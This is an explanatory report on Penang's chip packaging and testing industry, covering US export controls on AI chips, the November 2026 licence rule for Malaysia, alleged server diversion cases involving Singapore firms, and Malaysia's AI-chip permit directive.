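# Penang's chip industry under US export controls, AI-chip diversion concerns and tariffs

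## What does Penang's chip industry do, and how can US policy reach it?

Penang, a small state on the northwest coast of peninsular Malaysia, is the centre of the country's semiconductor industry. Its factories mostly handle the last stage of chipmaking, called assembly and test. They take finished silicon wafers from plants elsewhere, cut them into chips, package the chips and check that they work. American companies started much of this work in the 1970s and still own or pay for a large part of it.

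That makes Penang sensitive to decisions in Washington. Since January 2025 the US government has repeatedly rewritten its export controls on AI chips, pressed Malaysia to stop such chips from reaching China, and announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. Since 19 November 2026 a new rule has required a US licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia. Some of these policies affect Penang's factories, while others mainly affect data centres. Most of Malaysia's large data centres are in Johor, at the southern end of the peninsula.

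### From wafer to finished chip

The way an AMD processor is made shows where Penang fits in. AMD, an American chip designer, owns no wafer plants. According to its 2025 annual report, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the wafers for most of AMD's high-performance chips. Each wafer is a silicon disc carrying many copies of the same circuit, called dies. The wafers then go from TSMC to AMD's assembly and test partners in the Asia-Pacific region.

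One of those partners is TF-AMD, in Penang. Its majority owner is Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging company. Tongfu's annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), describes the packaging steps. Machines add tiny metal contacts, called bumps, to the wafer, grind it thin and cut it into individual dies. They mount each die on a base and connect the two with fine wires or by turning the die face down so that its bumps meet the base. Then they seal the die in resin. The package protects the die and gives it contacts large enough for a circuit board.

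Chips can be tested twice, first on the wafer, to avoid paying to package defective dies, and again after packaging. AMD then sells the chip to a cloud company, a computer maker or a distributor. Every step between the finished wafer and the finished chip can take place in Penang, though TF-AMD's operation there began bumping and wafer testing only in October 2025.

A contractor that does this for other firms is called an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company. Intel does similar work in Penang on its own chips. The state also has many electronics manufacturing services companies, which solder finished chips onto circuit boards or build whole devices.

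### How big the cluster is

The Penang Institute, a local think tank, counts more than 1,000 companies and over 200,000 jobs in the state's electrical and electronics sector. Nearly 40 of the companies either assemble and test chips under contract or provide electronics manufacturing services.

Penang's electrical and electronics exports are large and have recently grown fast. They totalled RM358.1 billion (roughly US$80 billion) in 2024, or 60% of the national total, according to the *Manufacturing* page of InvestPenang, the state's investment agency. The Penang Institute has a later figure of RM436.9 billion, apparently for 2025. In the first half of 2026 alone, exports exceeded RM350 billion, up more than 80% on a year earlier, according to The Star's *Penang records RM350bil in E&E exports in 1H26, needs more skilled talent* (2026).

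That half-year figure is hard to reconcile with the national ones. Entrepreneur's *After Building a Chip Manufacturing Hub, Penang Wants a Bigger Slice* (2026) cites chief minister Chow Kon Yeow for the same figure, and he puts Penang's share of Malaysia's electronics exports at more than 60%. Malaysia would then have exported about RM580 billion of electronics in six months. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes nearly RM800 billion in electronics exports in 2026* (2026), published in June, reports a forecast of nearly RM800 billion for the whole year. Either exports are growing faster than forecast or the two sets of figures count different things.

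Export values also overstate what Penang earns. The export value of a processor includes the full price of a wafer made elsewhere. The Penang Institute puts the sector's contribution to GDP at RM42 billion in 2024, or about 12 sen of local value for each ringgit of exports. Exports can therefore rise sharply when more expensive chips pass through, without a comparable rise in local wages and profits.

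Semiconductors make up about 65% of Malaysia's electronics exports, according to The Business Times. Seasia's *Penang's Silicon Shield* (2026) puts Penang's share of the country's chip exports at 80%, the only figure in circulation, but gives no source for it. Applied to the 2024 totals, that share would mean chips made up nearly nine-tenths of Penang's electronics exports, which seems high for a state with so many plants building circuit boards and instruments.

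The statistic that visitors to Penang are most likely to hear is Malaysia's 13% share of the world market for chip assembly, testing and packaging. InvestPenang attributes most of that share to Penang. Sources from both 2025 and 2026 give the same figure without explaining how it was calculated, and estimates of the market's size differ widely. The Penang Institute values the world market for outsourced assembly and testing at US$5 billion in 2025, but Tongfu alone had revenue of nearly US$4 billion that year. Tongfu, citing the research firm Gartner, puts packaging and testing as a whole at US$89 billion. The 13% is best read as "a large share" because it is too uncertain to convert into a dollar value.

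Exports to the United States are better documented, at least for 2024. The brokerage TA Securities put Malaysia's chip exports to the US that year at RM60.6 billion, in Focus Malaysia's *Malaysia's semiconductor exports face tariff risks, but impact may be limited*. Official percentages in The Star's *Malaysia, US trade rises to RM325.2bil in 2024, driven by E&E exports* (2025) give a slightly lower figure, about RM56 billion. The Star's *E&E exports to US rise to RM325bil for last year* (2025), published a day later, mislabelled total two-way trade between the countries as electronics exports. The Statistics Department published the 2024 percentages only in December 2025, so the 2025 figures would arrive about now on the same timetable. There is no reliable total for 2026 yet.

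On these numbers, perhaps 15% of Malaysia's chip exports go directly to the US, but American influence on the industry extends well beyond these direct exports. TA Securities estimates that American firms operating in Malaysia account for about 65% of its chip exports to the US. Inari, a Malaysian OSAT, earns a sizeable part of its revenue from US customers but ships nothing to the US, because its parts go first to other companies that build them into modules or finished products.

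### Who owns the plants

US export controls depend on who owns a factory as well as where it is. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls, extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to cover companies anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

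Most of Penang's major companies are safe by that test. InvestPenang's *Why Penang* page lists Intel, Hewlett-Packard, AMD, Bosch, Osram and Hitachi among the eight pioneer investors of the 1970s, and many of their plants survive under the same or successor names. The table sorts the main companies by their ultimate parent's home country.

| Parent's headquarters | Companies with operations in Penang |
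|---|---|
| United States | Intel, Broadcom, Analog Devices (chips); Jabil, Sanmina, Plexus, Benchmark (contract electronics); Lam Research, MKS (chipmaking equipment); Keysight (test instruments) |
| Europe | Infineon, Bosch, ams-OSRAM |
| Japan | Renesas, Ibiden |
| Taiwan | ASE |
| Malaysia | Inari, ViTrox, Pentamaster, Greatech |
| China | TF-AMD |

The US was still Penang's largest source of foreign investment as of September 2025, followed by China, according to the Penang Institute. The US company MKS is spending more than RM400 million on a factory there that should create over 1,000 jobs, The Sun reported.

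The Malaysian firms are strongest in machinery. The Star's *More than 30 local ATE companies in Penang* (2026) reported over 30 local makers of automated test equipment in November. At least ten are listed on the Malaysian stock exchange, with a combined value of about RM40 billion.

TF-AMD has an American name, but a Chinese company controls it, so a test based on ultimate parentage would treat it as Chinese. Its Penang plant was American until the last decade. In October 2015 AMD (2015) announced a US$436 million deal to transfer 85% of its Penang and Suzhou factories, with about 1,700 employees, to the company now called Tongfu. Tongfu's report of April 2026 still gives its indirect stake in the Penang company as 85%. AMD remains a partner as well as a customer. AMD (2026) reported that it still held stakes in assembly and test ventures on 27 June, and that it had bought US$1.2 billion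 of services from such affiliates in six months.

Tongfu says it is AMD's main packaging and test supplier, handling more than 80% of the relevant products. It serves the Chinese market from Suzhou and overseas customers from Penang. In 2022 TF-AMD announced a second, RM2 billion Penang site at Batu Kawan on the mainland, with more than 3,000 jobs expected, according to MIDA's *Semiconductor firm TF AMD's RM2b manufacturing plant in Penang to be ready*.

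Other Chinese companies also own chip factories in Malaysia, and their number may be growing. Huatian, another Chinese packaging company, completed its purchase of Unisem, a Malaysian-listed OSAT, in January 2019, according to Huatian's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026). Unisem's Malaysian factories are in neighbouring Perak, so it is not in the table. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes more Chinese chip companies setting up a corporate entity in Singapore and a factory in Malaysia. A licence test based on the ultimate parent would still count these companies as Chinese if that parent remains in China.

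### How much of the work is AI chips?

There is no reliable figure for how much of Penang's chip trade falls under US export controls. Trade statistics can't provide one because customs codes sort chips by function, such as processor or memory, while the export rules sort them largely by computing power.

The US measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the maximum number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, doubled because each counts as two operations, then multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under the October 2023 thresholds, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more counts as advanced, and so do some less powerful chips if their performance is high enough for their area. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. A power-management chip or a light sensor falls far below the threshold,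 even if it ends up inside an AI server.

Penang does some advanced work. Tongfu reports that its plant there has passed validation to package products that combine several dies made with 3-nanometre technology, which is among the most advanced in production. It also says it is building up capacity for AI and other high-performance chips in Penang and Suzhou. It does not disclose what share of its Penang output these chips represent, or how many of them would cross the US threshold.

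Other Penang firms supply the AI boom indirectly. The Penang Institute cites Pentamaster's orders for factory automation used in advanced packaging and AI servers, Greatech's data-centre projects, and ViTrox's inspection machines for AI server makers. The state also does a great deal of older business in LEDs, car electronics, sensors and consumer devices. Legally "advanced" AI chips are probably a minority of the units Penang handles and a larger, unknown share of their value. That would still leave the state exposed to the AI market. In November, The Star's *Penang must prepare for possible downturn in electronics sector, says Reezal* (2026) attributed the current boom to demand for AI and semiconductors and reported a warning that it might not last.

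### Three routes from Washington

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular place or buyer, and the US requires one for some goods even when they move between two foreign countries. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls the furthest. Under it, a chip made abroad can fall under US law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them, and if the chip and its destination meet the rule's other conditions. Advanced chip plants everywhere depend on American tools, so a powerful chip that arrives in Penang on a Taiwanese wafer may need a US licence to be shipped onward, although it has never been in the United States. A Penang packager therefore needs to know what each chip can do, who designed it and who will receive it.

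The US applies pressure over diversion through the Malaysian government. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one the exporter had permission to supply, for instance by ordering AI servers for a Malaysian data centre and moving them on to China. It differs from transshipment, which is moving goods through one country on the way to another and is lawful unless it breaks a rule or a permit condition. American officials cannot search cargo in Malaysian ports on their own authority. They need Malaysia's trade ministry and customs service to do it, and they can offer or withhold access to chips in return. The suspected smuggling involves finished AI chips and servers, so the most likely places to find it are the data centres, chiefly in Johor, and the traders who supply them. For Penang's manufacturers, the same policy mostly means paperwork at the border.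 This matters because the state's electronics exports are worth more than three times its GDP, and it is developing a new free commercial zone at its airport to move more freight.

The US can impose tariffs without cooperation from anyone in Malaysia. A tariff is a tax on imports, which the American importer pays at the US border, and it affects Penang through orders and investment plans. Because so few of the Malaysian OSATs' products go straight to the US, TA Securities expected tariffs to hurt them mainly indirectly, if higher prices led Americans to buy fewer electronics. Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, said in TechTRP's March 2025 *Penang's Tech Industry Braces For Impact From US Trade Policies* that a 25% duty on every country would leave Malaysia competing on equal terms, while a 10% duty against rivals' 25% would be "a big advantage". Chow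 complained that much of the harm would fall on American companies, since they own so many of the factories. A tariff can also change where those companies decide to build their next factories, long before it affects the export figures.

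## How have US export controls treated Malaysia, and what do they require of Penang's factories?

Until January 2025, sellers needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to China and dozens of other countries, but not to Malaysia unless the buyer's ultimate parent company was in China or another arms-embargoed country. Since then, the US has planned a quota for Malaysia, which BIS never enforced, and now requires a licence. Both measures are aimed mainly at data centres. Penang's packaging plants also face a less familiar rule about proving that a chip is not an advanced AI chip, and the November 2026 licence rule tightened it.

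### The quota that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. The US and 18 close allies could buy with few limits, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Malaysia was in the large middle group, commonly called Tier 2.

Each Tier 2 country had a limit of 790 million TPP for chips sold under ordinary licences from 2025 through 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards the country's limit.

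Large data-centre operators could apply for trusted status, which came with a separate allowance. For a company based outside the top tier, that allowance rose to about 5.06 billion TPP per country by the end of 2027, or 320,000 H100s. This was more than six times the country limit. An operator from the US or a close ally could put up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country.

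These limits would have mattered far more in Johor than in Penang, because chips sent to Penang for packaging are shipped out again afterward, and the rule had a separate exception for manufacturing.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The rule nevertheless remained in the regulations, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) said that a policy of not enforcing it was still in effect a year later. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule restricting AI-chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, with exemptions to avoid disrupting supply chains, but the draft led to nothing for 16 months.

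### The November 2026 licence rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so moving a chip from a warehouse in Penang to a data centre in Johor can need a US licence.

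Shipments to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, as long as the sender reports them. The exemption should cover an American cloud company's data centre in Johor and Intel's factory in Penang. It does not cover a Malaysian-owned data centre or a Taiwanese-owned packaging plant, though packaging plants may have another way to avoid needing a licence.

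BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include restrictions on imports from them, further licence requirements, a lower status in the US export control system, and bans on supplying particular companies. Import restrictions would be the most serious for Penang, because its factories could lose American sales over chips that went missing from a data centre or a trader's warehouse elsewhere in Malaysia.

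The rule is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A separate control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips if the sender knows a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting the work between buildings.

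Before this rule, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. Data centres that were supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

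### The presumption that packagers face

The foundry due diligence rule, which BIS (2025) published one day after the AI Diffusion Rule, matters more to Penang's packagers. A foundry makes wafers to other firms' designs. BIS worried that a customer could order dies that each fell below the US thresholds, then pay a packager to combine them into a product that exceeded the thresholds, and that the foundry might never find out. Even a foundry that kept control of packaging could struggle to work out a chip's performance from its design file, and its contract might forbid it to examine the file.

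BIS therefore turned to the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which factories can check more easily. When a foundry or an OSAT ships a logic chip, it must presume that the chip is an advanced AI chip for data centres if it was made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or if it has non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors. Unless the company can overcome this presumption, it must follow all the licence requirements for advanced AI chips.

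This covers many ordinary products, including processors for phones, laptops and cars with a TPP far below 4,800. It leaves out LEDs, most sensors and older power chips.

The 2025 rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption. The November 2026 rule removed two of them for some designers, including those in Malaysia.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must show | If the designer is in Malaysia or its ultimate parent is based there |
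|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | The chip's performance is below the AI-chip thresholds | Still available |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed since 19 November 2026 |
| An OSAT on the approved list | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed since 19 November 2026 |

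The transistor limit applies to the whole package, so splitting a design across several dies does not avoid it. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory found in most AI chips, the 2025 rule raises the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An H100 has 80 billion.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, as well as AMD, Analog Devices, Broadcom, Infineon and Intel, which all have operations in Penang. When a Penang plant packages a less powerful chip for an approved designer, a datasheet with the chip's performance figures is enough.

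"Authorised" is a looser status for designers that BIS has not yet vetted. It is open to companies based in Taiwan or certain allied countries that agree to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes to BIS. Malaysia and Singapore are not among those countries. The status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but BIS (2026) postponed this to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer will count as authorised for only 180 days after it applies for full approval. A Penang packager with smaller Taiwanese or European customers has a reason to ask them now whether they plan to apply.

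### Which Penang packagers are on the list?

The approved OSAT list has 24 names, including Intel and Taiwan's ASE, which both have plants in Penang. KESM Industries is the only Malaysian company on the list. The list names companies, not factories, so ASE's Penang plant is presumably covered through its Taiwanese parent.

Neither Inari, the Malaysian OSAT, nor TF-AMD is on the list. TF-AMD cannot join because BIS rejects applicants whose ultimate parent is in China. An unlisted OSAT can still package advanced logic chips, but BIS does not accept its transistor count, so it depends on the designer's status. This restricts TF-AMD less than it might, because its main customer, AMD, is an approved designer and can vouch for any processor below the AI-chip thresholds.

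The November change makes being listed much less valuable when the customer is in a restricted country. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the two transistor-count routes no longer work if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five newly restricted countries or in a country that already faced AI-chip controls, such as China or Russia. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a design company in Southeast Asia, keeping each chip's transistor count under the limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make it.

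The country requirement also makes the presumption more important, because treating a chip as "advanced" can now mean that a shipment to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia needs a licence. The presumption probably had little effect on such shipments while BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement.

A Malaysian chip designer can still apply for approval, but it must disclose its ownership, describe the chips it plans to make and agree to visits by US officials. The reviewing committee also considers the export controls of the applicant's home country, so the Malaysian government's own enforcement can affect its designers' chances of approval.

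### Can AI chips still enter Penang without a licence?

In many cases, companies can probably send advanced AI chips to Penang for packaging without a licence. The November rule keeps the Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) licence exception, according to Morrison Foerster. Under its January 2025 terms, ACM covers advanced AI chips sent to a private company for development, production or storage. US export rules define production to include assembly and testing, so packaging in Penang counts as production.

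ACM has two important conditions: the chip must come from an approved or authorised designer, and the company receiving it must not have its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. If those terms still apply, Nvidia could have AI chips packaged at ASE's Penang plant without a licence, but AMD could not use ACM to send its AI accelerators to TF-AMD.

ACM does not cover the use of the finished chip. Once a chip leaves the factory for a data centre, whether it needs a licence depends on its destination and who owns the recipient.

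### One chip, two designers

Suppose ASE's Penang plant packages a networking chip made in Taiwan with a 5-nanometre process. The chip has 20 billion transistors, no high-bandwidth memory and a TPP far below 4,800. If Broadcom designed the chip, Broadcom supplies the performance figures and the presumption no longer applies. The wafers can enter Penang and the finished chips can leave without an AI-chip licence.

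Now suppose the designer is an unlisted start-up in Penang or Singapore. Before 19 November, ASE could have vouched for the transistor count. It no longer can, so both the foundry and ASE must treat the product as an advanced AI chip, even if they are confident that it isn't one. ACM is unavailable because the designer is neither approved nor authorised, and the exclusion for American recipients does not cover a Taiwanese-owned plant. The foundry would need a licence to send the wafers to Penang, and delivering the finished chips to the start-up would also require one, even within Penang.

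If the chip were as powerful as an H100, the American designer would face controls too, because no datasheet could show that the chip was below the threshold. The designer could still use ACM for packaging. Sending the finished chip from Penang to a Malaysian-owned data centre would require a licence, while sending it to an American-owned one would fall under the exclusion. The start-up would need a licence from the beginning.

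Most of Penang's largest customers are in Broadcom's position. The start-up's position matters more for the future because Malaysia wants to design more of its own chips. A new design company now needs US government approval before its more advanced products can move as freely as a competitor's.

### Malaysia's response

The rule took effect on 19 November, and the Malaysian government's first concern was data centres. The day before, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the US to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data-centre services to third parties, The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported. Once Washington had officially communicated the requirements, his ministry, MITI, would notify 117 approved data-centre projects to ensure that they complied, according to Malaysiakini's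 *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

A lot of investment depends on the answers. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa sees the greatest risk in projects that rely on demand from Chinese companies.

The Star's *Penang SMEs wary of impact from tighter US chip export curbs* (2026) reported on 19 November that small and medium-sized firms in Penang feared stalled projects and delayed orders. Most of these firms are unlikely to ship advanced AI chips themselves, and the new country requirement does not cover a metal part or an ordinary test machine. But they could still lose work if their customers postpone projects while they figure out the rule. The same day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought*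 (2026) reported a call for better guidance and support for companies dealing with US licensing. The request seems reasonable, since two identical chips on the same packaging line can need different paperwork.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had concerns about the restrictions but said Malaysia also had to consider the American companies investing in its chip industry.

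The rule applies to the chips, whoever sells them, and is least strict for American recipients, so it does not divide companies the way Anwar's position suggests. The non-American investors he wants to protect are the ones who need licences, and Malaysia cannot exempt them.

By 6 December Anwar sounded more worried about the factories. He called the matter "quite worrying" but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He told Johari and another minister to meet chipmakers and assess the impact, because tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He had also raised the matter with the prime minister of Singapore, which faces the same licence requirement. *PM arah MITI teliti kesan sekatan AS terhadap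 pengeluar cip tempatan* (Abd. Halim, 2026) also reported that Anwar had instructed MITI to study the effects on the local semiconductor industry.

The rule as written seems unlikely to eliminate tens of thousands of factory jobs. Much of the work in Penang involves chips too old or too simple to trigger the presumption, or comes from designers BIS has already approved. Losses on that scale would probably require BIS to impose the import restrictions it has only threatened, or large American customers to move work elsewhere.

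The US argues that controls on physical shipments achieve little if a Chinese company can rent the same chips abroad. BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing that gap and, unusually, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang.

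That argument is strongest for data centres, where renting had been a legal way around the shipping ban. It also explains the packaging changes, since a front company can lie about its owners as well as its chips. But until BIS has vetted a genuine Malaysian start-up, the rule requires the start-up's packager in Penang to treat it the same way as a front company.

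## What is known about AI chips diverted through Malaysia, and what has Malaysia done about it?

BIS justified its November 2026 licence rule partly by citing a higher than normal risk of diversion in Malaysia. Traders have moved AI servers through the country under false labels, and servers sold to a Malaysian customer have reportedly turned up in China. But most of the public record is allegations and charges that no court has yet tested.

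No publicly known case involves a Penang factory. The cases involve finished servers, the companies that trade them, data centres, and Kuala Lumpur's airport. Customs has not named the Malaysian companies that handled two seized shipments, so one of them could have a Penang address, but there is no evidence that a chip packager was involved.

### The Singapore server case

The best-documented case began in Singapore. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged three men. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia, a group of Singapore technology companies. The third, Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

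The defendants are accused of lying to server makers about who would use their products. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei and Woon allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Li allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out. Prosecutors valued the transactions at US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer asked for proof of the value attributed to his client.

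In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but he did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia. He had asked the US and Malaysia for information.

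Prosecutors also charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. In July they added fraud charges against all four people and money-laundering charges against the three Aperia executives, and charged four companies, three of them in the Aperia group. Li also faces a charge of fraudulent trading. Police barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which Wei allegedly bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

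In November 2026 prosecutors extended the 2025 case to Aperia's customers by charging a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly bought the servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, and Shi faces one charge for each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

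If each server held the standard eight AI chips, 917 servers would contain about 7,300. The reported charges do not specify the chips, so this is only an indication of scale.

By mid-November, five people and six companies faced charges, with no reported convictions. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have to prove fraud or money laundering under Singapore law. They can do that without proving that any chips reached China, so even convictions might leave the servers' final destination unknown.

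### What is alleged about Megaspeed?

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that gives customers, including Chinese ones, remote access to Nvidia chips. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, has an office in Johor and imports servers for use in rented data centres.

The Megaspeed investigation and the Aperia prosecutions began with the same inquiry. In February 2025 Singapore started investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The suspected route was also the same, through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly onward. But Singapore had not charged Megaspeed when the ministry published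 its account on 12 November, and the 917-server charges concern different companies.

Police concluded in February 2026 that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

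The ministry complained that Super Micro had provided limited cooperation and that the US had given little help despite repeated requests. The Department of Justice (2026) puts more emphasis on US efforts, reporting that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Department of Justice now leads a criminal investigation, and it announced no charges against Megaspeed in its statement of 16 November.

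A week later BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone supplying them with goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. In the listing, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), but did not say that diversion had taken place.

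Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and takes export controls seriously. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company has hired an American law firm to count its graphics processors and check its compliance. A credible count could show whether the chips are still in the data centres. It would not show who had been using them, though renting them to Chinese customers was generally legal under US export rules until November 2026.

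Malaysia's position changed within days. On 10 November, Trade Minister Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal request from a foreign authority. On 13 November, his ministry, MITI, said it had not cleared either company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Prime Minister Anwar said the same day that there was no indication of Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

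Anwar also said that neither Singapore nor the US had made a formal request. This seems to conflict with Shanmugam's statement that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information in early 2025. The earlier request may have concerned only Aperia's servers, or Malaysia may not have considered it formal.

The blacklisting had quicker effects. MITI said that two of the seven companies, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, were listed under Malaysia (The Star, *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list*, 2026). Faisal's *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia's investment agency will advise data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven. DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, is moving to end Speedmatrix's lease of 18 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit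 amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

### How Malaysia's permit requirement works

Malaysia's main legal response was Directive No. 1/2025, which MITI's Strategic Trade Controller issued on 14 July 2025. It covers the export, transshipment and transit of advanced AI chips under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's regular control list but might contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

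Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) and another law firm, Baker McKenzie, describe the procedure:

1. The exporter checks the product against the specifications in the directive's first annex. These cover advanced chips, computers and assemblies containing them, and some information-security equipment. The main chip category closely follows the US one. It leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.
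2. The exporter considers whether it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the product may be used in a "restricted activity". This means supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with someone who does.
3. If so, the exporter emails an AI Chip Assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before shipment.
4. The secretariat decides whether the shipment may go ahead and tells the exporter whether it needs a permit. A permit application must include a re-export licence from the originating country and the manufacturer's export classification.

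A company that knowingly breaks the notification rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million. An individual faces a fine of up to RM10 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The maximum penalties for unintentional violations are half as large.

MITI described the measure differently that day, saying that all exports, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*. The lawyers found that the directive covers chips from any country, but requires notice only if the exporter knows or suspects a link to a restricted activity.

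The narrower reading would leave a large gap. An exporter would not have to notify MITI before sending Nvidia chips to a Chinese internet company that wants to train a chatbot, because the company has no obvious connection to weapons of mass destruction. The shipment might still break US law.

Customs seems to follow MITI's broader description. When customs announced seizures in 2026, it said re-exporting the servers required a permit, and the reports mention no suspected weapons link. A Malaysian court could still take the narrower view.

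For example, a Penang packager shipping finished AI chips to a server factory in Taiwan would normally have nothing to notify under the lawyers' reading, but would need a permit under MITI's if the chips counted as US-origin. Whether they do is not obvious when an American company designed the chips but a Taiwanese company made the wafers. It is also unclear what the packager should attach to its permit application if the US does not require a re-export licence for the shipment.

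The Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association supported the measure, but its president, Wong Siew Hai, said companies needed clearer instructions on what to report and what counted as notification, according to Khoo Mohd Sani in *AI Chip Trade Permit Ensures Malaysia’s Compliance, Credibility*.

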